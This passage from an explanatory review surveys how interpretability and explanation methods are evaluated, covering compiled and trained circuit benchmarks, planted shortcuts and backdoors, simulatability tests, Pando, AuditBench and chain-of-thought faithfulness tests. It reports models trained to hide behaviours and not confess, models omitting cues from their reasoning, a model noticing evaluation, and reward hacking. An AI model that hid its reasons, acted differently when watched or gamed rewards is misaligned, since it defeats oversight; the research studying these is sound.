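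Ground truth must also come from outside the methods under test. Amiri, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*, generated data from known equations and used them to evaluate LIME. *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023) instead treated close agreement with LIME as evidence that its own ground truth for images was correct. That check is circular if the aim is to evaluate LIME, because it would miss any error that LIME and the ground truth shared.

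### Compiling a program into a network

The most direct way to know a network's mechanism is to set its weights by hand, as in the A OR B network. Anyone can verify that network by reading its weights and trying both inputs. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) automates this for transformers with a compiler that turns programs into weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer.

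One of their programs computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the input "xacx", it marks each "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. It then averages the marks up to and including each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Tracr lists the program's operations and works out what values each can produce. It turns operations on single positions, such as marking an "x", into feed-forward blocks, and operations that combine positions, such as averaging, into attention heads. It then arranges these components in layers, gives every variable its own place in the activations and writes the weights. In the compiled network, one feed-forward block marks each "x" and one attention head averages the marks. The standard transformer layout adds two more blocks that do nothing, so a circuit method that includes either of them has made a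 mistake.

Checking a compiled model is relatively easy because the network was not trained and so could not have learned a different solution. The builders need only check that the compiler works and that the outputs match the program's. But a compiled network looks very little like a trained one. Most of its weights and activations are zero, and each variable has its own place, whereas trained networks often seem to pack many variables into overlapping directions. Lindner and colleagues also compressed some of their networks to produce such overlap, but components that did nothing before compression still did nothing afterwards.

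### Training a network to contain a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, wanted networks that had known circuits but looked more like ordinary trained ones. They built 86 small transformers, 85 of them from Tracr programs and one from a simplified circuit for the name-completion task. For each, they chose which parts of the new network should correspond to which steps of the program. Training then penalised three kinds of failure:

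1. The network gives the wrong output for an ordinary input.
2. The researchers replace the result of one step with its value from another input, in both the program and the network, and the two outputs differ.
3. They replace the activation of a component outside the circuit with its value from another input, and the network's output changes.

Earlier researchers had trained networks with only the first two penalties. Gupta and colleagues use a network that should compute 3x + 2 in one of its three nodes to show why this is not enough. The network can pass every test on that node while the other two nodes also affect the output. In their experiments, networks trained without the third penalty often had components outside the intended circuit that affected the output.

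Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until the second and third kinds of failure no longer occurred on validation inputs. They then tested the circuits with kinds of replacement not used in training. When they replaced activations with their averages, only components in the circuit affected the output, but when they used zeros, some components outside it did too. They say this may mean that the planted circuits are not entirely correct, or that zero replacement is unreliable.

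The choice of replacement value can change the result for a harmless reason. Suppose a component outside the circuit always outputs 5, and a later component subtracts 5. Replacing the first component's output with its average, or with its activation from another input, leaves the 5 in place, but replacing it with zero lowers the final output by 5. The first component does not help process the input, but the network depends on it to run correctly. Whether it belongs in the explanation depends on whether the explanation is meant to cover such constants.

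#### What the benchmark found

When the true circuit is known, researchers can count a method's mistakes. If the circuit has 10 connections and the method returns 12, of which 9 are correct, its precision is 9/12 (75%) and its recall is 9/10 (90%). *MIB* (2025), a larger benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a network with a known circuit for the name-completion task so that evaluators can calculate precision and recall as well as faithfulness.

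On InterpBench, ACDC identified the true connections significantly better than Subnetwork Probing, which learns which parts of a network to keep. An earlier comparison using circuits that researchers had found by hand showed little difference between the two. EAP-IG did about as well as ACDC, while plain EAP did poorly.

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* that the collection is less varied than its size suggests. After comparing the circuits, they excluded 48 models that had the same circuits as 8 others, and one more because its released version was defective. They also tried to build 30 new models with the same training procedure, but 21 failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on held-out inputs and one program took too long to compile, which left 8.

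The results also depended on how they scored the methods. Their main score was the area under a curve, roughly the chance that a true connection ranks above a false one. They first drew the curve from circuits of ten fixed sizes. On 16 held-out models, a method adapted from PGExplainer, a tool for explaining another type of network, then had a median of 0.950 and ranked slightly above a method of their own. When they used every possible cut-off instead, its median fell to 0.887 and ACDC ranked first with 0.979. So even when the right answer is known, which method is best depends on which mistakes the evaluator decides matter.

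### Planting shortcuts and backdoors

Researchers can also plant a mechanism, such as a shortcut or a backdoor, through the training data. A shortcut is an easy clue that predicts the label, such as a watermark that appears only on pictures of horses. A backdoor is a rule that makes the model produce a chosen output whenever a trigger appears. Researchers planted mechanisms, through training or by writing them in directly, in the models that Rawal and colleagues trained to discriminate secretly, Zhou and Shah's reviews with planted words, and Anthropic's chocolate-favoring model. Pando, a benchmark discussed in the next section, also relies on planted rules.

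Putting a clue in the data does not guarantee that the model will use it. To check, the builders can add the watermark to pictures of ships. If the model labels 2 of 100 ship pictures as horses without the watermark and 95 with it, the watermark caused nearly all of the errors in the watermarked pictures. The builders can also remove the watermark from pictures of horses, and repeat the test on a model trained without watermarks.

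Even then, they do not know the right explanation for every picture. If the model also recognises horses without a watermark, either the horse or the watermark is enough for it to label a watermarked picture of a horse correctly. An explanation that highlights only the horse is then incomplete but not clearly wrong. The watermarked ships make better test cases because nothing else in those pictures suggests a horse.

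A backdoored model may learn a different trigger from the one its builders intended. For example, if the intended trigger is "blue teapot", the model might respond to "teapot" alone. An accurate attribution would then give "blue" no credit, and an evaluator who expected both words would wrongly score the attribution as inaccurate. Builders should therefore also test parts and variations of the trigger before using it as ground truth.

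These checks can help test feature attribution because they show which part of the input the model responds to. They don't show which internal components produce the response, so testing circuits requires the kind of control over those components that InterpBench provides.

### Do the results carry over to ordinary models?

A single constructed case can refute a general claim. The two-feature example, however unrealistic, disproves the claim that SHAP gives credit only to features associated with the target. To show that a method usually works, though, the constructed cases must resemble the models people want to explain.

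Gupta and colleagues argue that their benchmark is useful even though its models are tiny. They regard it as a worst-case analysis, because a method that cannot find the right circuit in a small network with one task will not give faithful results in a large language model. They also offer evidence that their networks behave more like ordinary ones than compiled networks do. Their networks' weights are distributed similarly to those of networks trained normally on the same task. When they used ACDC to choose which components to disable, the accuracy of their networks also correlated more closely with that of ordinary networks than the accuracy of compiled Tracr networks did.

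The argument from failure is reasonable when the built case is an easier version of the real one. But building a mechanism can also create difficulties that ordinary models do not have. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their networks were very small, perhaps because they had trained the networks until they passed the intervention tests perfectly. They suggest this as one reason plain EAP, which relies on gradients, did poorly. If they are right, EAP's failure may be a poor guide to how it would do on networks trained differently. Clark and colleagues likewise acknowledge that a benchmark such as theirs could lead people to reject a method that is good enough for its real purpose.

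Success is harder to generalize to language models. An InterpBench model has one algorithm and a clear boundary around its circuit, while a language model performs many tasks with shared components and may have backups for some of them. Gupta and colleagues did not use their models to evaluate sparse autoencoders because the models contained too few concepts for the results to mean much. Builders also keep only the networks that learned the intended solution, so methods are never tested on programs that are hard to train in this form, as most of Tan and colleagues' candidates were.

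The problem is greatest for methods that learn from built cases. Tan and colleagues trained a network to recognise circuits using examples from InterpBench-style models, and its median score on held-out models was 0.946. They kept related programs and circuits from appearing in both the training and held-out sets, so the network could not succeed by remembering near-copies. But all the examples came from the same training procedure, so the network may have learned signs of that procedure as well as of a circuit. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to InterpBench-style models and note that there is no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for real transformers.

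More realistic tests would reduce the gap. Gupta and colleagues propose putting many circuits in one model and matching the steps of a circuit to subspaces (sets of directions in the activations) instead of whole attention heads. An investigator could then check whether a method stays accurate as the models become more complicated, which would be better evidence than a high score on the simplest ones. She could also train a known shortcut into a copy of the model she wants to explain. If the method misses the shortcut, she has reason to doubt it on that model. If it finds the shortcut, she knows it can detect one mechanism among everything else the model does, though a mechanism added at the end of training may be easier to find than those learned earlier.

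## Testing whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour

An investigator who plants a shortcut in a copy of a model learns how an explanation method performs on that copy. To test an explanation of the original model, she can use the model's own outputs, the only ground truth that is always available. She gives a person or a program the explanation, asks for predictions of the model's outputs on new inputs, and compares them with the actual outputs. The explanation passes if the predictions are more accurate than those made without it.

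### Simulatability studies with people

A model is simulatable if a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two tests of this in 2017. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the output when the input is changed.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tried to isolate the effect of the explanations with four precautions:

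- They tested people on different inputs from the ones they explained, because some explanations give the answer away. LIME's, for example, include a predicted probability.
- They measured each person's accuracy before showing any explanations.
- They balanced inputs that the model got right with inputs that it got wrong, so that people could not succeed by guessing the true label.
- They required a prediction for every input, so that a method could not gain by explaining only a few easy cases.

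Hase and Bansal collected more than 2,100 predictions from students with some training in computing or statistics, who studied models of film reviews and of census records. LIME raised the students' accuracy by 11 points on the census records, with a margin of error of about 9, but by only 1 point on the reviews. A method that compares each input with a similar stored example improved counterfactual predictions by about 10 points. None of the other gains was statistically significant. Even these two are tentative, because 20 such comparisons at the 5% level would produce about one false positive on average if no method worked. In the forward test, students studied the same examples a second time before their final predictions, so practice may account for part of any gain.

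The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them in the counterfactual test. An explanation that combined several methods got some of the best ratings but did not clearly improve the students' predictions.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reports a stronger negative result. During training, participants could edit inputs and see how the prediction and explanation changed. Afterwards, they predicted the model's output on new inputs only slightly better than by guessing, and explanations did not improve their predictions, even when the model was linear.

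Recent results for language models' written explanations are more favourable. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used yes-or-no questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. People and language-model judges saw a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to an altered version. Seeing the model's explanation improved both groups' predictions. The average gain was about 31 percentage points for a weaker language-model judge and 15 for a stronger one, which already predicted many answers without the explanation.

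The judges could decline to guess, which is probably why the weaker one was right only 40.5% of the time on one set of yes-or-no questions before it saw explanations. Some of the gain may therefore come from the judges answering more often. The size of the gain also depended on how Hong and Roth altered the questions, so a single figure for an explanation's usefulness would be misleading.

The result of a simulation test depends on the reader as well as the explanation. If the reader's predictions do not become more accurate, the explanation may be uninformative or the reader may be unable to use it. An explanation that does improve accuracy may still be wrong about the mechanism. For example, the rule "The model approves anyone who earns over £40,000" could predict nearly every decision of a model that uses occupation and has no data on income.

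### AXE: a nearest-neighbour test

A fixed program can replace the human reader. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, proposed such a test, called AXE, for feature attributions on tabular data. It has four steps:

1. Take the n features with the largest scores in the explanation of one case, ignoring their signs.
2. Find the k recorded cases that are most similar on those features alone.
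3. Predict the output that the model gave most often for those k cases.
4. Check the prediction against the model's output for the original case.

The AXE score is the share of cases that the program predicts correctly. The selected features can differ from case to case, so the test differs from fitting one surrogate to the whole dataset. The search needs to exclude the case being predicted, which the published algorithm does not mention. Otherwise, with k = 1, the nearest case will usually be that same case, and almost any explanation will score perfectly.

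In one of Rawal and colleagues' examples, the data form four clusters centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and the model outputs 1 whenever the first feature is positive. If an explanation for the case (2, 2) ranks the first feature highest, the neighbours come from the two clusters on the right, where the model always outputs 1, so the prediction is correct. If the explanation ranks the second feature highest, the neighbours come from the two upper clusters, where the outputs are split evenly, so the prediction is no better than chance.

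PGI, a removal-style score, handles this case badly. It changes the explanation's top-ranked feature by a random amount and measures the change in output. The case is two units from the point where the output switches, so small changes have no effect, whichever feature is ranked top. Large changes do affect the output, but often produce inputs unlike any in the data.

#### Three principles

Rawal and colleagues designed AXE around three principles. Local contextualization means that a measure should not rank the same explanation highest for every case. Model relativism means that it should not rank the same explanation highest for every model. On-manifold evaluation means that its score should not depend on the model's behaviour on inputs unlike the real data.

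They argue that common ways of comparing an explanation with a linear model's weights break the first two. Suppose the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. Under a measure that checks only signs and ranks, an explanation gets full marks if both its scores are positive and the first is larger. The same explanation would get full marks if the weights were 0.99 and 0.01, although the second feature would then hardly matter.

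*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) applies the principles to a Rashomon set, a group of models that perform about equally well. If two models reach their predictions in different ways, their explanations should differ, to help people choose between them. If the models work the same way on real data and differ only on artificial inputs, their explanations should match.

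The criticism of rank-based measures also partly applies to AXE. Its results depend on the model, because it predicts the model's outputs, but it uses only the order of an explanation's scores by absolute value. For a given model, scores of (0.7, 0.3), (0.99, 0.01) and (−0.7, 0.3) all get the same result.

Adopting the third principle is a choice about what an explanation should describe. The principle suits an auditor who wants to know how a lender treats real applicants, but not an engineer worried about a faulty sensor.

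#### Results on deceptive models

The main experiment used ten models whose predictions depend on race or gender. They are of the kind that Slack and colleagues designed to hide this dependence from LIME and SHAP. For each model, Rawal and colleagues scored a correct explanation, which named the sensitive feature, and false ones, which named an irrelevant feature. AXE scored the correct explanation higher for all ten models. PGI failed to do so for three, and a companion score that changes the least important features failed for seven. The 2026 paper reports the same results.

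Honest explanations scored between 0.96 and 1, but false ones still scored 0.68 to 0.77. The false ones probably scored this high because one output was more common than the other, so even an irrelevant feature led to many correct predictions. An AXE score of 0.75 therefore needs to be compared with the accuracy of always predicting the most common output.

Like Rule of Thumb, AXE needs only logged predictions and supports only claims about association. It cannot distinguish a feature the model uses from one that always occurs with that feature.

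### Why the baseline needs the same queries

Methods that use a network's internals must be tested against a baseline stricter than chance, one with the same queries and outputs but no internal access. To compute gradients for ten inputs, an investigator has to run the model on them, and the ten outputs are informative by themselves. Suppose chance accuracy is 50%, and she can predict 75% of new outputs from the ten examples alone and 76% when she also has the internal method's results. The method has improved her accuracy by one percentage point, but a comparison with chance would put the improvement at 26.

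A model may also describe its own rule when someone asks. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this the elicitation confounder: an internal method can appear to have discovered something that a simple question would have revealed. They prove a limit on how much the internal results can add:

Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

D is the set of queries and outputs, V is any text the model produced about its reasons, and W is the internal method's results. X is a new input and Y is the model's output for it. Acc is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the listed information. I is the amount of information W adds about Y when D, V and X are already known. If I is 0.02 nats, adding W can raise accuracy by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If W adds no information, the gain is zero.

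An ideal predictor never does worse with extra information, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help. Irrelevant details can worsen the predictions of real people and programs, so a measured gain may be negative.

### Pando

Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, to decide whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violates a policy. Each input had ten named fields, five with two possible values and five with numbers. A randomly generated decision tree determined the right answer from one to four of the fields. For example, a policy rule might depend on the level of oversight, whether logging was on, and the estimated risk. The researchers kept only models that gave the right answer on more than 95% of validation inputs.

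The researchers trained a third of the models to follow each decision with a truthful reason, and another third to follow it with a false reason taken from a different tree that shared no fields with the real rule. They trained the remaining models only to make decisions. This let them control how much anyone could learn by asking a model for its reasons.

For each model, the researchers drew 100 inputs and revealed the model's decisions on ten. GPT-5.1 received these ten examples and, in most conditions, one further source of information, and wrote down the rule it inferred. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to the other 90 inputs. The table gives the percentage of decisions it predicted correctly.

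| Information besides the ten examples | Model gives no reason | Truthful reason | False reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Similarity to input tokens | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
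| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching is a form of gradient attribution that changes how the calculation passes back through the layers. The logit lens converts each layer's activations into the tokens the network would predict if it stopped at that layer. Circuit tracing draws a graph of the internal features that lead from the input to the output. Zhong and colleagues got a stated reason by giving the model its decision followed by "because" and letting it continue.

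When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them for their reasons worked better than any internal method. When they gave false reasons, asking was slightly worse than having no extra information. Relevance patching beat the examples alone by about four to six points in every condition, and plain gradients beat them by about three. No other internal method gave a reliable benefit.

With three examples instead of ten, the advantage of relevance patching grew to about ten points in the two conditions without truthful reasons. It shrank when the rules were complicated. For rules with four fields, relevance patching reached only 60.8%, compared with 57.2% for examples alone, on decisions split roughly evenly between yes and no.

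Predicting decisions on complicated rules requires knowing the tests applied to the fields as well as the fields themselves. A four-field tree contains 15 tests, many with their own numerical threshold. Zhong and colleagues therefore also scored how well GPT-5.1 identified the fields, using F1, which combines precision and recall. In models that gave no reasons, relevance patching raised F1 from 61.6% to 78.4%, a much larger gain than in accuracy.

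One of their other baselines was a program with no access to the model's internals. It generated 200,000 decision trees, kept those that fitted the ten examples, and combined their votes. It predicted 77.1% of decisions when models gave no reasons and 78.5% when they gave false ones, close to the gradient methods. The program had an advantage because it was built on the correct assumption that the rule was a decision tree, but its success shows that GPT-5.1 did not use all the information in the examples. Some of the gain from gradients might therefore be available without that access. Relevance patching was still clearly better at identifying fields, at 78.4% against 68.0%.

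#### What the internal methods measured

To find out why most of the methods failed, Zhong and colleagues analysed the scores each method gave to the five two-valued fields in 80 car-buying models. They measured how much of the variation in the scores depended on which field was being scored, then how much more they could account for by adding the field's value, and then by adding whether the model's rule used the field.

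| Method | Which field it is | Added by its value | Added by whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradients | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, distinctive features | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, features chosen by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Suppose a method always gives the field "condition" a high score and the field "colour" a low one, whether or not the model's rule uses them. Its scores differ widely between fields but give no information about the rule. The logit lens behaved much like this, whereas relevance patching gave a field a higher score mainly when the rule used it.

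The figures for sparse autoencoders are harder to interpret. Zhong and colleagues scored a field by adding up the activity of features whose written descriptions mentioned it. When they chose features by gradient, the descriptions hardly ever mentioned any of the fields. The features may have lacked the useful information, or they may have contained it but had descriptions that did not reveal it.

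Gradients also had an advantage because they measure how the output responds to each field, which is almost what the test required. The logit lens shows what a layer's activations would predict, so using it to rank input fields comes close to a claim mismatch. Pando is good evidence about which methods help with this task, but it is not a general ranking of them.

#### How far the results extend

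Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their models are small and their rules artificial. Every relevant fact appears in the input under its own name, whereas a real model may rely on something that no single word expresses. The ten examples were also random. An investigator who could choose her queries might learn the rule faster by changing one field at a time, which would make the baseline stronger.

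Like Gupta and colleagues, they argue that methods that fail in a simple setting are unlikely to succeed in harder ones. But the way the models were built may have put some methods at a disadvantage here too. The sparse autoencoders came from the original Gemma model and might not represent a rule that the model learned later. Adding general text to the training data, to keep the models closer to the original, did not help the internal methods catch up.

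An AI research agent spent about 25 hours testing 78 ways of combining and presenting the same signals. Its best version beat relevance patching by one or two points, which was mostly within the margin of error.

### Looking for an unknown behaviour

In Pando, the investigator knows that there is a rule and which ten fields it might involve, but an auditor often has to find a problem without knowing what kind it is. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter the user, and others subtly favour Russia's interests in discussions of policy. The researchers instilled each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the models not to confess.

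An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool had a second model write varied openings for the investigated model to continue as plain text, and it required no internal access. When the agent had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with conversation alone.

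Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, but lowered it by about 4 points on models given the stronger training. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little with any type of model.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce relevant evidence without helping the agent. One model wrote programs that only memorised the expected answers to tests. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Other tools misled the agent. Steering a model towards honesty by adding a pattern to its activations often made it claim faults it did not have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%.

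A low score in AuditBench can result from a weak tool or a weak agent, since a more capable agent might do better with the same evidence. Pando reduces this ambiguity by also analysing the methods' scores directly.

AuditBench does not use a matched baseline either. It limits how much the agent writes, but not how many prompts its tools send to the target model. The best tool sent many prompts at once, so part of its advantage may come from the extra outputs. The results can help someone choose tools for a real audit, where extra queries may be easy to get, but they are less useful for measuring how much internal access adds, which is why Zhong and colleagues fixed the number of queries.

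### When better predictions do not lead to better decisions

People often use predictions to choose what to do, but the most accurate predictor may not lead to the best choice. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) shows this with circuit editing in GPT-2 small. In the task where the model should complete a sentence with "Bob" rather than "Alice", the goal was to reduce Bob's lead by a chosen amount. Each available action disabled some combination of 13 attention heads, the same one for every prompt.

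If the target is a reduction of 1, the loss on a prompt is the distance between the actual reduction and 1. Suppose one combination reduces the lead by exactly 1 on every prompt, and another reduces it by 0 on half of them and by 2 on the rest. Both have an average effect of 1. The average loss is 0 for the first combination and 1 for the second, so someone who can predict only average effects has no way to choose between them. In general:

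average loss = |average effect − target| + penalty for variation between prompts

Erramilli first compared ways of predicting the average effect. Including terms for interactions between groups of heads reduced the prediction error by 19% compared with summing separate effects. But the average loss of the chosen combinations fell only from 1.016 to 1.015. The combinations chosen with the better predictor had average effects closer to the target, but their effects varied more between prompts.

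He then trained a predictor on the loss itself, using the same measurements and the same kind of formula. The table gives the average loss on new prompts. The GPT-2 target was a reduction of 1, and the figures for Qwen2.5-7B are averages over three targets.

| How the action was chosen | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted average effect closest to the target | 1.093 | 0.955 |
| Lowest predicted loss | 0.891 | 0.870 |
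| Do nothing | 1.000 | 1.727 |

Training on the loss reduced it by 18.5% in GPT-2 and 8.9% in Qwen. In GPT-2, the combinations chosen this way were further from the target on average (0.397 instead of 0.286), but the penalty for variation fell from 0.807 to 0.494.

The Qwen experiment used a different task, in which the model had to recall a value paired with a repeated key. It used eight heads that Erramilli had confirmed were involved, and only prompts on which the model already clearly favoured the right value over two alternatives. At the largest of the three targets, the two ways of choosing did about equally well.

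Erramilli chose the GPT-2 target after a pilot suggested that the new predictor would do well with it. When he later tried a target of 0.5, the new predictor still beat the predictor of average effects, but its loss was 46% higher than the loss from leaving the model alone.

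## Checking a language model's account of its own reasons

Pando's builders knew whether each of their models gave truthful or false reasons, but an investigator studying an ordinary model does not know this. The account is text the model produced, so it is another partial observation and may omit or misstate what led to the answer.

Each token a language model writes depends on the text before it, so a chain of thought can affect the answer that follows. An explanation the user requests afterwards cannot have affected the answer, but it may still describe the reasons accurately. Investigators can test both kinds of account by planting a cue or editing the input. With a chain of thought, they can also alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

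### Planting a cue

The cue test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a set of multiple-choice questions and record its answers.
2. Ask them again with a cue that favours a particular option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B.
3. Keep the questions on which the model switched to the option the cue favoured.
4. Count how many of the accounts for those questions mention the cue.

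In an invented example, an investigator asks a model 200 questions, and the cue changes 40 answers. The model mentions the cue when explaining 10 of those 40 answers, so the disclosure rate is 10/40, or 25%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 40%.

Some answers may have changed by chance, because a model's output is usually partly random. The investigator can check by asking the original questions twice. If about 8 answers switch to the same options without the cue, the cue probably caused only 32 of the 40 changes. The disclosure rate would then be 10/32, or 31%, assuming all ten mentions came from those 32 cases.

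She also has to decide what counts as a mention. An account might mention the cue but deny its influence, as in "The professor suggests B, but I will work it out myself", and then arrive at B through a weak argument. *Lie to Me* (2026), which tested several families of reasoning models, shows how much this decision matters. The overall disclosure rate was 69.7% when a language model judged the accounts and 82.6% when a combination of keyword matching and another model judged the same accounts. The gap was largest for cues that appealed to the user's opinion (43 percentage points) and to consistency (33).

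The rate also depends on which text the investigator reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used keywords to search the reasoning and the final answer separately for the cue in 10,506 cases where it had influenced the answer.

| Where the cue appears | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone reading the reasoning would find a disclosure rate of about 88%, and someone reading only the answers about 33%. If mentions in the two places were independent, about 4% of cases would mention the cue only in the answer, eight times the actual share. A keyword search counts text that merely repeats the cue as well as text that acknowledges its influence, so 88% probably overstates honest disclosure. The gap still matters to users who see only the final answer.

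### How disclosure rates have changed

Turpin and colleagues ran an influential early version of the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). One of their cues was to make (A) the right option in every example question. Their cues lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36%. They read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the cue.

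Those models were not trained to reason at length before answering. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) compared models with and without that training, using seven cues. When a cue changed DeepSeek R1's answer, the model mentioned it 59.4% of the time for one cue, between 6.4% and 34.1% for five others, and never for the last. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, did so no more than 6.7% of the time for any cue.

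A reasoning model that mentioned every cue it saw would have a perfect disclosure rate, but its accounts would not show which cues had changed its answers. The same study therefore measured precision, the share of mentions that came from cases where the answer had changed. For the cue that DeepSeek R1 disclosed most often, precision was 63%, so 37% of the mentions came from cases where the cue had not changed the answer.

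Chen, Benton and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), found average disclosure rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. The rates in *Lie to Me* are much higher, but the studies used different models, cues and judges, so the increase does not measure progress. The comparison between DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more informative because both received the same cues.

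### Cues nobody planted

An investigator can calculate a disclosure rate only for a cue she knows about. A model's answer may also depend on an applicant's name, the order of the options or a phrase that happened to accompany certain answers in its training data. Investigators who don't vary these won't notice that the model's accounts leave them out. The 25% in the invented example is therefore the rate for one kind of cue, not the share of all the model's reasons that appear in its accounts.

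Even a disclosure rate of 100% would not show that the accounts were complete. DeepSeek R1's rates varied so much between cues that a result for one planted cue is a poor guide to another, and a worse guide to influences nobody has identified. *Lie to Me* found that models disclosed cues involving social pressure less often than cues that invited them to break a rule.

The rate also leaves out cases where the cue influenced the model without changing its answer. Suppose the professor's remark led a model to skip a calculation, but the model would have chosen B even without the remark. Because the answer stays the same, this case is not counted.

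A model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on recent British research, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. A model may respond differently to a professor's opinion attached to an exam question, which is a familiar kind of test, than to a hint buried in a real user's documents.

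A low rate of mentioning the cue is easier to interpret than a high one. If a cue clearly changes answers but the model's accounts do not mention it, the accounts are an incomplete list of what drove those answers.

### Editing the input

Another test starts with the reason the model gave. Suppose a model refuses a loan and gives the applicant's income, which is below £30,000, as the reason. The investigator can change one fact in the application at a time and rerun the model after each change.

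| Edit | New decision | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Raise income to £35,000 | Approve | Income mattered in this case, as stated |
| Raise income to £35,000 | Refuse | The stated reason is wrong, or another reason is enough by itself |
| Change the postcode, which the account did not mention | Approve | The account left out something that mattered |
| Change the postcode | Refuse | The postcode made no difference by itself |

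The second row is ambiguous for the same reason as the A OR B network. If the applicant also has large debts, her low income and her debts might each be enough for a refusal, so raising her income alone would not change the decision even if the explanation was honest. The investigator can test this by reducing only the debts, raising only the income, and then doing both. If only the joint change leads to approval, income was one of two sufficient reasons, and the account was incomplete but not false.

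Asking the model for a fresh explanation after each edit is less useful. If the new explanation attributes the decision to the debts, they may have been a second reason all along, or the explanation may be a made-up justification for a decision the model would have reached anyway. Only further edits can distinguish the two.

Editing the input tests directly whether the output depends on the stated reason, whereas Hong and Roth test readers' predictions. Editing does not show how the network uses that reason internally, and it can reveal that the explanation omitted a fact only if the investigator thinks to edit that fact.

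Edits also need to be consistent. If the investigator raises the income on the form but leaves a payslip showing the old figure, the model may refuse because the documents conflict. Edited text can differ as much from a language model's training data as a half-grey photograph does from an image classifier's.

### Shortening or corrupting the reasoning

Investigators can test whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought by changing the chain of thought and keeping the question the same. Lanham and colleagues used several versions of this test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). In one, they cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately, and in another, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. They found that answers depended heavily on the written reasoning for some tasks and very little for others.

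Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an investigator removes all of a model's written reasoning on a set of arithmetic puzzles and only 20% of its answers stay the same. With half the reasoning restored, 45% match the originals. On general-knowledge questions, the figures are 93% and 95%. The model evidently needs its written reasoning for the puzzles, but it can usually reach the same answers on the general-knowledge questions without it.

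Inserting a mistake gives more specific evidence. If the reasoning contains "7 × 8 = 56", the investigator can change 56 to 54 and see whether the final answer falls by the corresponding amount. If it does, the answer depends on that line. If it does not, the model may have ignored the line or corrected the mistake, and she needs to read the text that follows to tell which.

A model's written reasoning can be an incomplete account even when the answer depends on every line of it. For example, a planted cue might lead the model to choose a particular formula, which it then applies step by step without mentioning the cue. Shortening or corrupting the reasoning would change the answer, so the reasoning would pass this test but fail the cue test. Reasoning can also be accurate even when removing it doesn't change the answer, because the model may have reached the answer internally by the same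 steps it wrote out.

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a study by Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which found that a model's chain of thought was more faithful when the model needed it to complete the task. This helps explain why cue tests often give poor results, since a model can follow a hint about a multiple-choice question without writing anything down.

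### Training on the evidence

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives measurements from the run, and Cheng (2026) quotes them in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any production model.

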